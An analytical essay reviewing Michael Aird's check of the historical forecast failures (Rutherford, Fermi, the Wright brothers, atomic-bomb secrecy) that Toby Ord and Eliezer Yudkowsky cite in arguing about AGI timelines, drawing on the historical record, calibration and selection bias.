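# Michael Aird's check of the failed technology forecasts cited by Toby Ord and Eliezer Yudkowsky

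## The argument from failed forecasts, and what Aird set out to check

In May 2020 Michael Aird posted *Failures in technology forecasting* on LessWrong, an online forum for discussing reasoning and artificial intelligence. He worked at the time with Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies existential risks (risks of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss), but wrote that the views in the post were his own. He planned the post as part of a series on *The Precipice*, a book about those risks that the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord had published two months earlier. The post, subtitled "A reply to Ord and Yudkowsky", also responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI.

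A technology forecast is a statement about whether or when a technology will exist. Ord and Yudkowsky both warn against relying on eminent scientists who call a technology impossible or decades away, and both tell stories of scientists who did so shortly before the technology arrived. Aird wanted to check how strong this evidence is. He largely agreed with the warning, but he thought that each story was a less clear example of a failed forecast than it first appears, and that a few stories picked to make a point are weak evidence of how often experts' forecasts fail.

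He examined four cases:

- In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of harnessing atomic energy as "moonshine", and by Ord's account the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction, in which neutrons from one nuclear reaction set off further reactions, the very next morning.
- In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi told Szilard that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility", and by the end of 1942 Fermi was running the first one.
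- The United States built the atomic bomb in secret, so that most of the world first learned of atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima in August 1945.
- In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that men would not fly for fifty years, and two years later the brothers flew.

Ord and Yudkowsky both cite the examples of Rutherford, Fermi and Wright, but only Yudkowsky cites the secrecy of the bomb. Aird notes that the computer scientist Stuart Russell also tells the Fermi story, for much the same purpose.

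### What Ord, Yudkowsky and Russell claim

Ord's claim is the most guarded. In the passage that Aird quotes, Ord grants that a confident denial by eminent scientists is a reason to be sceptical of a technology, but not a reason to bet our lives against it, because "their track record just isn't good enough for that". How reliable a forecast needs to be depends on what we could lose by relying on it. Denials that are right nineteen times in twenty would be good enough for an investor, but not for decisions where one wrong denial could kill everyone.

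Ord's own figures show how much this can matter. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he explains why he puts the existential risk from AI at 10% over the next hundred years. He sees about a 50% chance that humanity creates something more intelligent than itself this century and, if it does, a 20% chance that humanity loses control of its future. Multiplying the two gives 10%. A reader who trusted the scientists who think such machines are very distant, and so cut the 50% to 5%, would get 1% if the 20% stayed the same.

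Wiblin and colleagues open the same podcast page with sixteen of the 87 facts that Wiblin had copied from the book because they were surprising or seemed important. One of the sixteen combines Fermi's "remote possibility" and Wright's fifty years, without the footnotes in which Ord gives the fuller version of each story. Much of Aird's case comes from those footnotes.

Yudkowsky argued for a considerably stronger claim. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) was a response to people who proposed delaying work on AI alignment until artificial general intelligence (AGI) was closer. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, and AGI is AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Delaying makes sense only if some later event will make it clear to everyone that the time has come, and Yudkowsky denied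 that any such event would occur before an AGI was running.

Yudkowsky calls the missing event a fire alarm, after an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They had students fill out a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported it, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, and students sitting with two actors who feigned indifference responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks people hold back for fear of looking foolish, whatever they believe about the fire. An alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone hears it and knows that the others have heard it, so they can leave without embarrassment. A fire alarm for AGI would be a signal that made it common knowledge that AGI is near, and socially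 acceptable to say so. He expected many signs that AGI was near, but all of them open to dispute.

Yudkowsky used history as one of several supports for this. He wrote that key developments very often still seem decades away five years before they arrive, to the public, to most scientists and even to scientists in the inner circle, such as Wright and Fermi. He explained that a researcher who says "fifty years" is expressing a state of mind, roughly "I don't see how to do the thing", which feels the same whether the breakthrough is fifty years off or two. Some people were still in that state of mind while the Wright Flyer was flying somewhere out of their sight.

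Yudkowsky also argued that a breakthrough comes when the people with the best ideas cross some threshold, so its date depends on the peak of knowledge in a field, while almost everybody who offers an opinion has knowledge closer to the average. Three months before the first reactor ran, Fermi no longer thought that nuclear energy was decades away, because by then he could see how to get it. A physicist outside the project could not see this. Yudkowsky concluded that people outside the leading project can rarely predict the timing of a development more than a year or two ahead, and that if a few of them can, nobody else knows to listen to them. Four years later, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) distinguished more sharply between foreseeing a technology and knowing when it will arrive. People did foresee nuclear weapons and heavier-than-air flight, he wrote, but not that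 they would arrive in 1945 and 1903.

Yudkowsky also drew on evidence from AI. At a conference where a panel of well-known researchers had been agreeing that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. He also cited a 2017 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which 352 machine-learning researchers gave very different dates depending on the wording. They put a 50% chance on machines being able to do every task within 44 years, but on machines being able to do every occupation only within 121. Neither the panel nor the survey depends on Rutherford, Fermi or the Wrights, so Yudkowsky's scepticism about AI forecasts would still have some support without any of the four historical cases, though less.

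Russell's general claim is similar to Ord's. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), Russell objected to a report in which a group of AI researchers called superhuman robots probably impossible. He wrote that the report gave no argument for this and that nobody can insure against catastrophe by "betting against human ingenuity". He drew the article from his book *Human Compatible*, in which he also argues that sudden breakthroughs are unpredictable, according to Human Journey's summary.

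Russell's answer to people who say that superhuman AI is possible but too far off to worry about does not depend on failed forecasts. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to begin work, because nobody could say in advance how long a solution would take. Yudkowsky borrows a similar argument from Russell, in which aliens are due to land in thirty years. So even if a forecast of "not for decades" were perfectly reliable, there would still be a case for starting early. The stories of failed forecasts matter most to someone who thinks that work on the danger can wait and trusts experts to say for how long.

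### Three conclusions

It helps to separate three things that a reader might conclude from the four cases:

- (a) A confident expert denial can be wrong.
- (b) Such denials are usually wrong.
- (c) Nobody outside the leading project can time a breakthrough.

All three authors assert that a confident denial can be wrong, and one clear example is enough to prove it. Ord goes slightly further when he speaks of a track record, which depends on how often denials are wrong. He does not commit himself to the view that they usually fail, since denials could be right most of the time and still have too poor a record to stake lives on.

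Yudkowsky's tone comes close to that view, but he explicitly rejects it. He says that people who called flight decades away when it was decades away were right, and that a prediction of fifty years is no sign of a breakthrough in two. His "very often" applies to technologies that did arrive, many of which had looked distant shortly before. How often such denials turn out wrong is a separate question. Suppose experts had said that a hundred technologies were at least fifty years away, and ninety-five did take that long, while five arrived within a few years. A historian of those five could truthfully report that every one took the experts by surprise, even though the experts were right 95% of the time.

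Yudkowsky does assert (c), that outsiders cannot time a breakthrough. The underlying idea is that a forecast of "fifty years" carries almost no information. If people say it just as readily when a technology is near as when it is far off, a listener can't use it to tell which is true. This claim is more interesting than (b), but harder to establish from these four cases, because the technology was near in all of them. Testing it would also require knowing what people said about technologies that really were fifty years away.

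Aird fully accepts that a confident denial can be wrong. He also finds much of (c) plausible. He largely agrees that AGI will have no fire alarm, calls this an important insight, and thinks the history of nuclear weapons supports some version of it, though a less simple one than Yudkowsky's. But he is unsure how often confident denials are wrong. After going through the cases, he describes himself as mostly just very uncertain how far to trust experts' technology forecasts. He doesn't think the cases should change anyone's view much unless they started out assuming that experts are almost certainly right. He grants that many people may assume this without noticing, and that Ord and Yudkowsky do them a service by attacking the assumption.

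### Calibration and selection bias

Aird's doubt about frequency rests mainly on two ideas from statistics, one of which is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if the events she gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, the events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and so on. If a weather forecaster announces a 10% chance of rain on a hundred different days and it rains on about ten of them, her forecasts are well calibrated, and any one of those rainy days is no evidence against her. This is especially relevant to Fermi, who said, when a colleague pressed him, that by a "remote possibility" he meant ten percent. Aird points out that this estimate could have been sound even though the less likely outcome occurred, and that one would need to see many of Fermi's predictions, gathered without favouring the failures, to find out.

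The other idea is selection bias, the distortion that arises when someone picks examples because they fit a point, rather than at random. A film showing only the goals a goalkeeper let in would look much the same whether he saved 60% of the shots he faced or 90%. Aird guessed that the four cases were chosen in a similar way, by people who already had a point to make about experts and who looked for, or remembered, forecasts that fitted it. He added that he was calling the sample biased, not the authors. He also quoted the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, who had complained that in the argument over long-range forecasting, optimists list old predictions that look prescient and pessimists list ones that failed badly.

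### A limited aim

Aird shared the conclusion but checked the cases because they were Ord's main evidence for it and among Yudkowsky's main evidence, and because many people concerned with the long-term future base important beliefs on them. He wrote that it seemed healthy to "prod at each suspicious plank on its own terms, and update incrementally". He did not think the claims needed these particular cases, and he suspected that better evidence existed, though he had not looked for it.

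Some readers took the post for an attack. One commenter objected that everything Aird had fact-checked was accurate. The commenter argued that the Rutherford case as Aird described it helped Ord and Yudkowsky, that Aird conceded the facts about Fermi, and that he offered only speculation on the other two cases. Aird replied that the post "was not a takedown". He had checked the Fermi story by quoting Ord's own footnote and thinking about it, so it would have been very odd to catch Ord in an error. He had meant only that Ord and Yudkowsky imply that the cases support their claims more clearly than they do. He did reword a sentence in his conclusion about how little the cases should change anyone's mind, which he now thought was off.

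The reply is fair to what he wrote, since the post uses "less clear" and "murkier" throughout, starting in its first paragraphs. But it leaves him with a claim that is hard to get wrong, because almost any anecdote becomes murkier when someone reads the footnote. It would be more useful to know how much murkier, and Aird was not well placed to judge that. He worked mainly from Ord's notes for Rutherford, Fermi and Wright, and from what he called "quick Googling and skimming" for the bomb. Establishing what the three men said, and whether they meant it as a forecast, requires checking the historical record.

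## Rutherford and Fermi on atomic energy

Ord puts a single night between Rutherford's "moonshine" remark and Szilard's idea of the chain reaction. He qualifies this account in a footnote, which is the source of all three doubts that Aird raises in *Failures in technology forecasting*. Ord grants that the remark was partly a self-defeating prediction, because Rutherford's confidence annoyed Szilard into looking for a way to prove him wrong. He also grants that there is some debate about when Szilard had the idea and how much of it he had worked out. He mentions, too, the possibility that Rutherford knew better and was hiding a potential weapon.

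The historical record is relevant to all three of Aird's doubts. It is also relevant to whether Rutherford made the forecast at all, a question Aird did not raise.

### What Rutherford said

Rutherford spoke in Leicester on 11 September 1933, at the annual meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science. The reports differ on whether he was dismissing the methods of the day or dismissing atomic energy for good:

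- *The Times*, in a report that *Advent calendar #23* (2011) reproduces on the physics blog Backreaction, had Rutherford call the bombardment of atoms with protons "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy". Anyone who looked for power in the transformation of atoms, he went on, was talking moonshine.
- A short cable from London, the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), had him say that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine.
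- Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, a history of how scientists reacted to the discovery of fission, quote a narrower remark. In it, the people talking moonshine are those who think we can use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge".
- A. S. Eve's 1939 biography has the broadest version. Rutherford says there that physicists cannot control atomic energy to any commercially useful extent, and adds: "I believe we are not likely ever to be able to do so."

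The version in Badash and colleagues was true, and it is not a technology forecast. The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working in Rutherford's laboratory at Cambridge, had built a machine that fired protons at lithium and split some of the nuclei. Each split released about 17 million electron volts, but only about one proton in a hundred million hit a nucleus. At that rate, even protons with only 20,000 electron volts each would use over 100,000 times as much energy as they released, and no improvement then in sight would have closed that gap.

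Eve's version is a forecast that failed, since a reactor was producing electricity by 1951. Rutherford could have used all of these wordings in one speech. If he did, he was scornful about the existing methods and more guarded ("I believe", "not likely") about the distant future. That would still be a mistake by the leading authority, but a milder one than "moonshine" suggests.

### Was Rutherford hiding something?

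The suggestion that Rutherford was concealing his real opinion comes from a 2011 paper by the historian John Jenkin (spelled "Jenkins" in Ord's footnote). In the passage that *Advent calendar #23* quotes, Jenkin argues that Rutherford's later negative statements about atomic energy were "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" a new and terrible weapon.

Badash and colleagues report that in 1916, during the First World War, Rutherford said he hoped nobody would learn to release the energy of the atom until mankind had learned to live in peace. They also report that around 1930, at a Royal Society social event, he told Maurice Hankey, the secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, that experiments on the nucleus might someday matter to Britain's defence. Hankey took this for a real intuition, but Badash and colleagues find it hard to say whether it was that or idle chatter.

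Other evidence counts against Jenkin's view. Rutherford once told an old friend, the chemist Arthur Smithells, that he slept soundly and that Smithells shouldn't worry about atomic disintegration, because if it were feasible it would have happened long ago "on this ancient planet". He had less reason to mislead in a private remark. In January 1936, in a public lecture in honour of James Watt, he said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities, if only someone could find an efficient way to produce them in quantity. This was very close to the right answer, and someone trying to disguise the prospect would hardly have announced it to an audience. Badash and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for the 1933 remark, that newspaper talk of boundless energy irritated him. Rutherford was probably a sincere sceptic about particle accelerators who became less sure after seeing what neutrons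 could do.

Ord thinks that even if Jenkin were right, his own point would hold, because leading authorities' public statements would still be untrustworthy. Aird thinks it would hold only where the speaker might have a motive to conceal, such as fear of an attention hazard (the danger that talking about an idea draws harmful people's attention to it). Aird's narrower version seems right, but the evidence for concealment is so thin that the disagreement matters little.

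Rutherford's colleagues were divided. Three American scientists, the chemists Victor La Mer and Samuel Lind and the physicist Isidor Rabi, agreed with him in an Associated Press story that the *New York Herald Tribune* ran under the headline "Atom-Powered World Absurd, Scientists Told". H. H. Sheldon, who chaired the physics department at New York University, refused to believe that the discovery of new principles had ended. Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley was unsure of ultimate success but called it "purely a matter of marksmanship". Disagreement continued for years. In 1934 the Soviet physicist Lev Landau remarked that a reaction that was set off by neutrons and released more of them would solve the problem. Frédéric Joliot-Curie predicted explosive chain reactions in his 1935 Nobel lecture, but in January 1936 Niels Bohr told the Danish academy that the goal looked more remote the more physicists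 learned. Someone who had asked several physicists, and not only the most famous one, would have been rightly uncertain.

### Szilard's idea and the next five years

Szilard had left Germany for London in 1933. He later recalled that he read Rutherford's remark in a newspaper, thought about it as he walked, and had the idea of a chain reaction while crossing a street. If an element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the number of neutrons would keep doubling, and a large enough lump would release energy on an industrial scale or explode.

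It is doubtful that Szilard made his discovery "the very next morning". He could date the episode only to August, September or October. The order of events in Badash and colleagues' account also rules out an overnight discovery. They write that Szilard, bothered by the remark, first went to Cambridge and proposed to Rutherford a chain reaction of alpha particles and protons. Rutherford knew how rarely such particles hit anything and was exasperated. Szilard told a friend that he had been "thrown out of Rutherford's office". They introduce the idea of using neutrons only after describing this visit, and they suggest that the cool reception may have led him to it.

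Szilard's idea was also a long way from a technology. He applied for a patent in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, but he did not know of any element that would behave as he needed. His favourite candidate was beryllium, which looked unstable only because the published mass of helium was wrong. One of his worked examples relied on a heavy form of the neutron that nobody had observed. He named uranium and thorium in a draft claim but later removed that claim. The leading British physicists thought his scheme would not work, and according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), they were right about the mechanisms he was then considering.

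Rutherford did not know about fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus such as uranium. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, found the evidence for it in December 1938, five years after his speech.

This affects the argument over whether Rutherford's remark was self-defeating. Aird had written that Rutherford's error was less surprising because the remark was directly connected to Szilard's idea, which had not simply been about to arrive anyway. One commenter on *Failures in technology forecasting* replied that this made things worse for forecasters, because Rutherford could hardly have foreseen that his dismissal would prompt the discovery, which shows how unpredictable technology is. The commenter added that if dismissals regularly backfired, the most dangerous technologies would be those that experts dismissed most firmly. Aird still felt that his point had some merit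 but found it hard to explain, and he took the replies as a sign that it had less merit than he had thought. He kept a narrower version, that a confident dismissal of AGI might spur annoyed researchers to build it sooner.

Both sides overrate the connection. Rutherford's remark may have provoked Szilard, but it did not prompt Hahn and Strassmann's discovery of fission, after which other physicists thought of a chain reaction without Szilard's help. The remark may have sped up the arrival of atomic energy a little, since Szilard later drafted the letter in which Einstein warned President Roosevelt about uranium. But atomic energy would very probably have arrived even if Rutherford had said nothing. His forecast, in Eve's wording, failed gradually over eighteen years.

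### Fermi's ten per cent

Szilard was at Princeton in January 1939 when he heard about fission. He reasoned that the fragments of a split uranium nucleus were too heavy for their charge and must shed neutrons, which might sustain a chain reaction and lead to bombs. He wanted to keep this from Germany. He asked Rabi, who worked at Columbia University in New York, to speak to Enrico Fermi, who had just arrived there.

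The only account of what followed is Szilard's, which he taped many years later and which appears in *The Intellectual Migration*. Rabi told Szilard that Fermi's answer was "Nuts!", and the two of them went to ask Fermi why. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that uranium gave off neutrons when it split, and that someone could then make a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote "if it means that we may die of it". He said that if he had pneumonia and his doctor gave him a ten per cent chance of dying, he would get excited about it.

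Szilard had a personal stake in his account, since he was recalling an argument in which he had been proved right. Aird raises this kind of doubt about Wilbur Wright's recollection of his own forecast, but not about Szilard's recollection of Fermi's forecast.

Even taken at face value, the account differs from the usual story in several ways. Fermi had thought of the chain reaction independently and had already discussed it at a meeting in Washington, so he was not dismissing someone else's idea. The message he called "nuts" included a request for secrecy, and Weart presents the word as his response to that request. Fermi's ten per cent was the probability that a chain reaction was physically possible, with no date attached. It required both that fission releases neutrons and that there are enough of them to keep a reaction going.

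Szilard and Walter Zinn answered the question about neutrons within weeks, detecting them in an afternoon on 3 March 1939. Fermi's group soon detected them by another method. The other question was not answered until 2 December 1942, when Fermi's team in Chicago started up the first reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium.

Aird concludes that Fermi communicated very badly but may not have forecast badly. He thinks most people would take "remote possibility" to mean far less than 10%, but a calibrated forecaster who meant 10% could have been unlucky.

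It is possible to say how much the number matters. Compare the hypothesis that Fermi was calibrated with the hypothesis that he was much too sceptical, so that things he gave a 10% chance happened half the time. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Here it is

0.5 / 0.1 = 5,

so the chain reaction favours the sceptical Fermi by only 5 to 1. A reader who was 90% sure beforehand that Fermi was calibrated started with odds of 9 to 1, should now have odds of 9 to 5, and so should still be about 64% sure. Had Fermi meant one per cent, the ratio would have been 50 to 1, and the same reader would have dropped to about 15%. Rabi's question therefore makes the case ten times weaker as evidence that Fermi was a bad forecaster. Even the 5 to 1 is generous, because it treats the remark as a random draw from Fermi's forecasts,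 when people remember it because it failed.

Commenters made two good replies to Aird. One was that people act on the words they hear. If experts privately put the chance at 10% but call it "remote" in public, their listeners are as badly off as if the experts were wrong. Aird answered that a listener can ask for a number, as Rabi did, though he agreed that AI experts often have reasons not to give one. The other reply was that the exact figure is a distraction. Less than four years before he ran a reactor, Fermi, the best-placed physicist in the world, thought a chain reaction was probably impossible, so he must have lacked most of the information he needed. Aird accepted that such forecasts are very hard, but he had been asking how often experts get them wrong.

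The complaint about wording applies much more to Ord than to Yudkowsky. Ord's main text mentions only the "remote possibility" and leaves the number to a footnote. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay on fire alarms said that Fermi had voiced 90% confidence that a chain reaction was impossible, which is equivalent to the ten per cent chance in Ord's footnote. Yudkowsky, however, gives no citation for his further claim that Fermi later put nuclear energy fifty years away, if it was possible at all. He made the same claim from memory in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal’s Wager is Even Worse* (2013). His argument that even insiders cannot time a breakthrough depends on this remark, because the ten per cent estimate does not cover timing.

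The exchange supports Ord's warning against betting our lives on a denial even if Fermi was perfectly calibrated, because a one-in-ten chance of a catastrophe is enough to act on. Rabi disagreed with Fermi about how to respond to the ten per cent chance, not about the estimate itself. Szilard remembered his own quarrel with Fermi in the same way. He and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing the possibility down, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

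### Did Fermi have a reason?

In a 2013 post, Yudkowsky questioned where Fermi's ten per cent came from. He knew of no physical reason to think a chain reaction unlikely, and suspected that Fermi had made the number up to appear solemnly skeptical. He wrote that if Fermi had foreseen Rabi's reply, he would have said one per cent. On this view, the lesson is that Fermi's estimate should have been higher than ten per cent.

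Within weeks Yudkowsky partly took this back. In *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism* (2013) he reported an argument that every route to a nuclear weapon depended on uranium-235, a form that makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. If the Earth had not happened to contain enough of it, bombs would have been almost impossible, so Fermi's estimate "may have actually been justifiable". This is a good argument that the world came close to having no chain reaction, but Fermi cannot have been relying on it, because Bohr did not propose the special role of uranium-235 until February 1939, after the conversation.

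Fermi's reason, according to Weart, was that he thought it unlikely that a splitting nucleus would release enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. This was a sensible worry, because each fission releases about 2.5 neutrons and many of those are lost. For a chain reaction to grow in a pile of natural uranium, each fission must cause more than one new fission on average, and the best that anyone could achieve was about 1.1. Physicists at the time had to calculate this number from three quantities that they could each measure only to within about 20%. That left an error of about 35% in the result, so nobody in January 1939 could have known whether the number would exceed one.

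Fermi's doubt that fission releases any neutrons at all is harder to defend. Szilard had inferred that it must. In Berkeley, Robert Oppenheimer first "proved" that fission was impossible, but according to Badash and colleagues, he suggested within minutes of seeing the evidence that neutrons should accompany it. Fermi's estimate of ten per cent was therefore probably too low, though not absurd, and he did not stick to it. By late February, a news release quoted him as saying that a chain reaction was certainly possible.

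*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* (2025), on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, returns to the harsher reading. It asks what physical argument Fermi could have had for saying "Nuts!", but omits his worry about the number of neutrons and that he had thought of the chain reaction himself. It also presents him as a sceptic almost until the pile ran. This contradicts Szilard's reminiscences, in which he and Fermi were both inclined to believe in the spring of 1939 that uranium and water would sustain a reaction, until a colleague found the flaw.

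A footnote on the same page rejects one defence of Fermi, that the Earth would already have exploded if chain reactions were possible, on the grounds that people invent such arguments after the fact and can always find a plausible argument for a false conclusion. But physicists did reason this way at the time. Otto Frisch, who had helped to explain fission, concluded from the existence of uranium deposits that there could not be enough neutrons for a chain reaction, and Rutherford had told Smithells something similar. The footnote is right that the argument is weak, because engineers can arrange uranium in ways that nature does not. Still, serious physicists believed it, and this supports Yudkowsky's distrust of expert intuition better than his guess that Fermi made up a number.

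### Szilard's letter to the Admiralty

Aird does not mention Szilard's own misjudgement, the best documented in this history. By 1938 Szilard had moved to America and was testing indium, another element that had seemed promising, but his experiments in Rochester showed that neutrons did not split it. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent on the chain reaction because, as he recalled in *The Intellectual Migration*, he could not make the process work. Hahn and Strassmann found the evidence for fission that month. On 26 January 1939 Szilard sent a telegram to cancel the letter, and the patent survived.

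The letter and the telegram are dated, so the evidence here does not depend on a newspaper's paraphrase or an old man's memory of a conversation. Szilard also had no wish to be sceptical. He had believed in the chain reaction for five years, longer than anyone else, and he gave up just as two chemists in Berlin were finding what he needed. His letter is a clear case of the state of mind that Yudkowsky describes, in which a researcher cannot see how to do something and cannot tell that the answer is weeks away. It is not a failed forecast in the sense that Ord and Yudkowsky want, because Szilard did not say that a chain reaction was impossible or fifty years away.

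## The Wright brothers' flight and the secrecy of the atomic bomb

Szilard's loss of hope is recorded in a dated document. Wilbur Wright's is harder to establish, because the evidence is a speech he gave seven years later. Accepting a gold medal from the Aéro-Club de France on 5 November 1908, he said that in 1901 he had told Orville "that men would not fly for 50 years". He was joking at his own expense to an audience of admirers. Ord's quotation, in a footnote, ends with the brothers' success two years later. The website Great Aviation Quotes includes the next sentence, in which Wilbur says that this proof of his "inability as a prophet" gave him such a shock that he had refrained from prediction ever since.

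In *Failures in technology forecasting*, Aird offers three explanations for Wilbur Wright's story other than a sincere forecast that failed. Wilbur could have made it up to make the achievement sound more remarkable. His memory could have distorted or embellished the remark over the years. Or he could have said it out of frustration, without meaning it as a prediction. Aird adds that even a sincere forecast would have been one brief private remark during years of work, so it might have little bearing on the forecasts that experts make in public.

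### Wilbur Wright in 1901

Aird did not look for other evidence about that summer, but some exists. The brothers spent July and August 1901 on the North Carolina coast testing their second glider. They had designed it from published tables of air pressure, and it produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. Wilbur later testified in a patent suit that when they went home they considered the experiments a failure and doubted they would ever resume them, and that he had predicted men would fly someday but not within the brothers' lifetime. In Fred Kelly's 1943 biography, which Orville authorised, Wilbur says on the way home that men would not fly for a thousand years.

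These accounts agree about the occasion and the mood but differ on the number of years. Wilbur was 34, so "fifty years" and "not in our lifetime" mean much the same thing, while "a thousand years" is plainly an exclamation. All the accounts come from the two brothers, and a story about how hopeless the problem had looked could have helped their patent. Still, Wilbur probably didn't invent it all, since he reported the glider's poor lift to an audience of engineers within weeks.

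The frustration reading best fits what Wilbur did next, which would be odd behaviour for someone with a settled belief that flight was fifty years off. On 18 September 1901, about four weeks after coming home, he lectured to the Western Society of Engineers in Chicago. He said the main unsolved problem was balancing and steering a machine in the air, and that solving it would bring the age of flying machines because the other difficulties were minor, but he gave no date. That autumn the brothers built a small wind tunnel, tested model wings in it and found that the published figures were unreliable.

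If the remark was an outburst, it supports Yudkowsky's point better than Ord's. Ord writes that Wilbur "predicted" flight was at least fifty years away, which suggests a considered judgement. Yudkowsky already reads "fifty years" as an expression of Wilbur's state of mind, which is close to what Aird means by frustration. The remark was also private, which helps Yudkowsky because Wilbur had no audience to impress and knew as much about flying as anyone alive. But judging by the Chicago lecture, Wilbur might have declined to give a date if someone had calmly asked him for one a month later.

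The Wrights made public forecasts despite Wilbur's vow. An undated newspaper item, *Another Hope Fading*, reports their opinion that the flying machine would not revolutionise transport and would be useful mainly in war and for reaching inaccessible places. Just before sailing to join Wilbur in Europe, Orville told a reporter that the aeroplane would never do much passenger business, according to an old report reprinted in Northeastern NC Stories' *Aeroplane's Limitations as Seen by an Expert* (2020). They were right about war and badly wrong about passengers. Both forecasts concern the uses of a technology that already existed, so they don't bear directly on Ord's claim, but they are better examples of experts misjudging the future in public than the remark usually quoted.

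### The scientists who called flight impossible

Ord writes that the "staggering list" of eminent scientists who thought flight impossible or decades away is so familiar that it is a cliché, and gives no examples. Yudkowsky linked to an unsourced list of quotations. Aird searched for the first and last of them. The first appeared to be genuine, but he found only other pages repeating the last. He guessed that there might well be many real denials and many apocryphal ones, and the three best-known examples support this guess.

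Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* begins with the physicist Lord Kelvin, who supposedly declared in 1895 that "heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible". Today in Science History marks this as a misquotation with no known authentic source. The evidence for Kelvin's view is a letter to B. F. S. Baden-Powell, a British officer who was trying to rebuild the Aeronautical Society after it had dwindled to three members. In Quotewise's wording, Kelvin told him that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning" and did not expect good results from the trials he had heard of. The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a series on the history of technology, shortens this to a lack of faith in "flight", omitting the exception for balloons. Mr. Miskatonic, in the internet forum discussion *The Wright Flyer*, dates the letter to 1896 and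 finds it much less laughable in context than the "impossible" line. Kelvin was certainly a sceptic, but in this private letter he did not claim to have shown that flight was impossible.

The astronomer Simon Newcomb came much closer to claiming that. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (Newcomb, 1901), which appeared in *McClure's Magazine* within weeks of Wilbur's outburst, he argued from a law of scale. If an inventor doubles every dimension of a flying machine, its weight goes up by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 but its wing area by only 2 × 2 = 4. In general, multiplying the dimensions by k multiplies the wing area per unit of weight by

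k² / k³ = 1 / k.

Newcomb therefore expected the smallest machines to fly first. He thought a watchmaker would build the first successful one, and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect. He thought carrying a man would take "some new metal or some new force".

Newcomb's most famous sentence is from his *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906). He wrote that no possible combination of known substances, machinery and forces could make a practicable machine for flying long distances, and that this seemed as completely demonstrated as any physical fact could be. The Wrights had already flown in December 1903. Newcomb explains in the preface that the chapter comes mainly from an article in *The Independent*, with parts from *McClure's*. The *Independent* article appeared on 22 October 1903, so he may have written the sentence before the flight, but he kept it in a book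 published three years later. By then Wilbur had flown 24 miles without landing, so the claim was wrong even with the qualifier "long distances".

The word "known" limits Newcomb's claim. He allowed that a material a hundred times as strong as steel, together with some new form of force, might change the answer, as might a way of reversing gravity. Today in Science History quotes him in 1903 as even calling it "quite likely" that people in the twentieth century would see natural forces that let them fly between continents faster than a bird. In the book this became "not impossible". William Beaty's *Re: Newcomb's paper* (1999) reproduces other passages from 1903 that are also more guarded, such as a warning that the pilot's weight "may well prove an insurmountable obstacle".

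The law of scale is correct, but it applies only to larger copies of the same design. Alexander Graham Bell had pointed this out, and Newcomb conceded in the same chapter that it was "quite true", without changing his conclusion. The Wrights needed no new metal. They stretched cloth over wooden frames, braced the frames with wire and added a light petrol engine. Newcomb also asked how a pilot could stop, since a machine that lost speed would fall as "a dead mass". Glider pilots, including the Wrights, had already landed safely many hundreds of times. Newcomb was confidently wrong about something that people working on flight already knew, which is the error Yudkowsky expects from people without the most advanced knowledge in a field.

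Newcomb had also considered the argument from failed forecasts. In 1901 he declined to give a flat no on flight, because critics would remind him of philosophers who had called things impossible that later happened. He replied that past wonders do not make every wonder likely, least of all one "long sought and never found". His example was squaring the circle, which mathematicians had attempted for thousands of years before proving it impossible. This is a fair point, and Aird makes a similar one about selected examples, but Newcomb was still wrong about flight.

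The third example is a *New York Times* editorial, *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly* (1903), published just after a flying machine built by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, fell into the Potomac. The writer suggested that mathematicians and mechanics might evolve one that really flew in "from one million to ten million years". This is the end of a joke about evolution, though lists of bad predictions present it as a forecast. In the joke, a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to learn to fly, a bird without wings ten thousand, and lifeless matter much longer. On 10 December, the paper more seriously advised Langley to stop wasting his time and money on such experiments, as Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky* (2011) recounts. The Wrights flew one week later. The second editorial is more embarrassing, though it is advice to Langley rather than a forecast.

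Only Newcomb fits Ord's description of an eminent scientist who publicly denied that flight was possible. Langley was also eminent, but he believed in flight enough to build a flying machine, so someone who consulted several scientists in 1903 would have heard both views.

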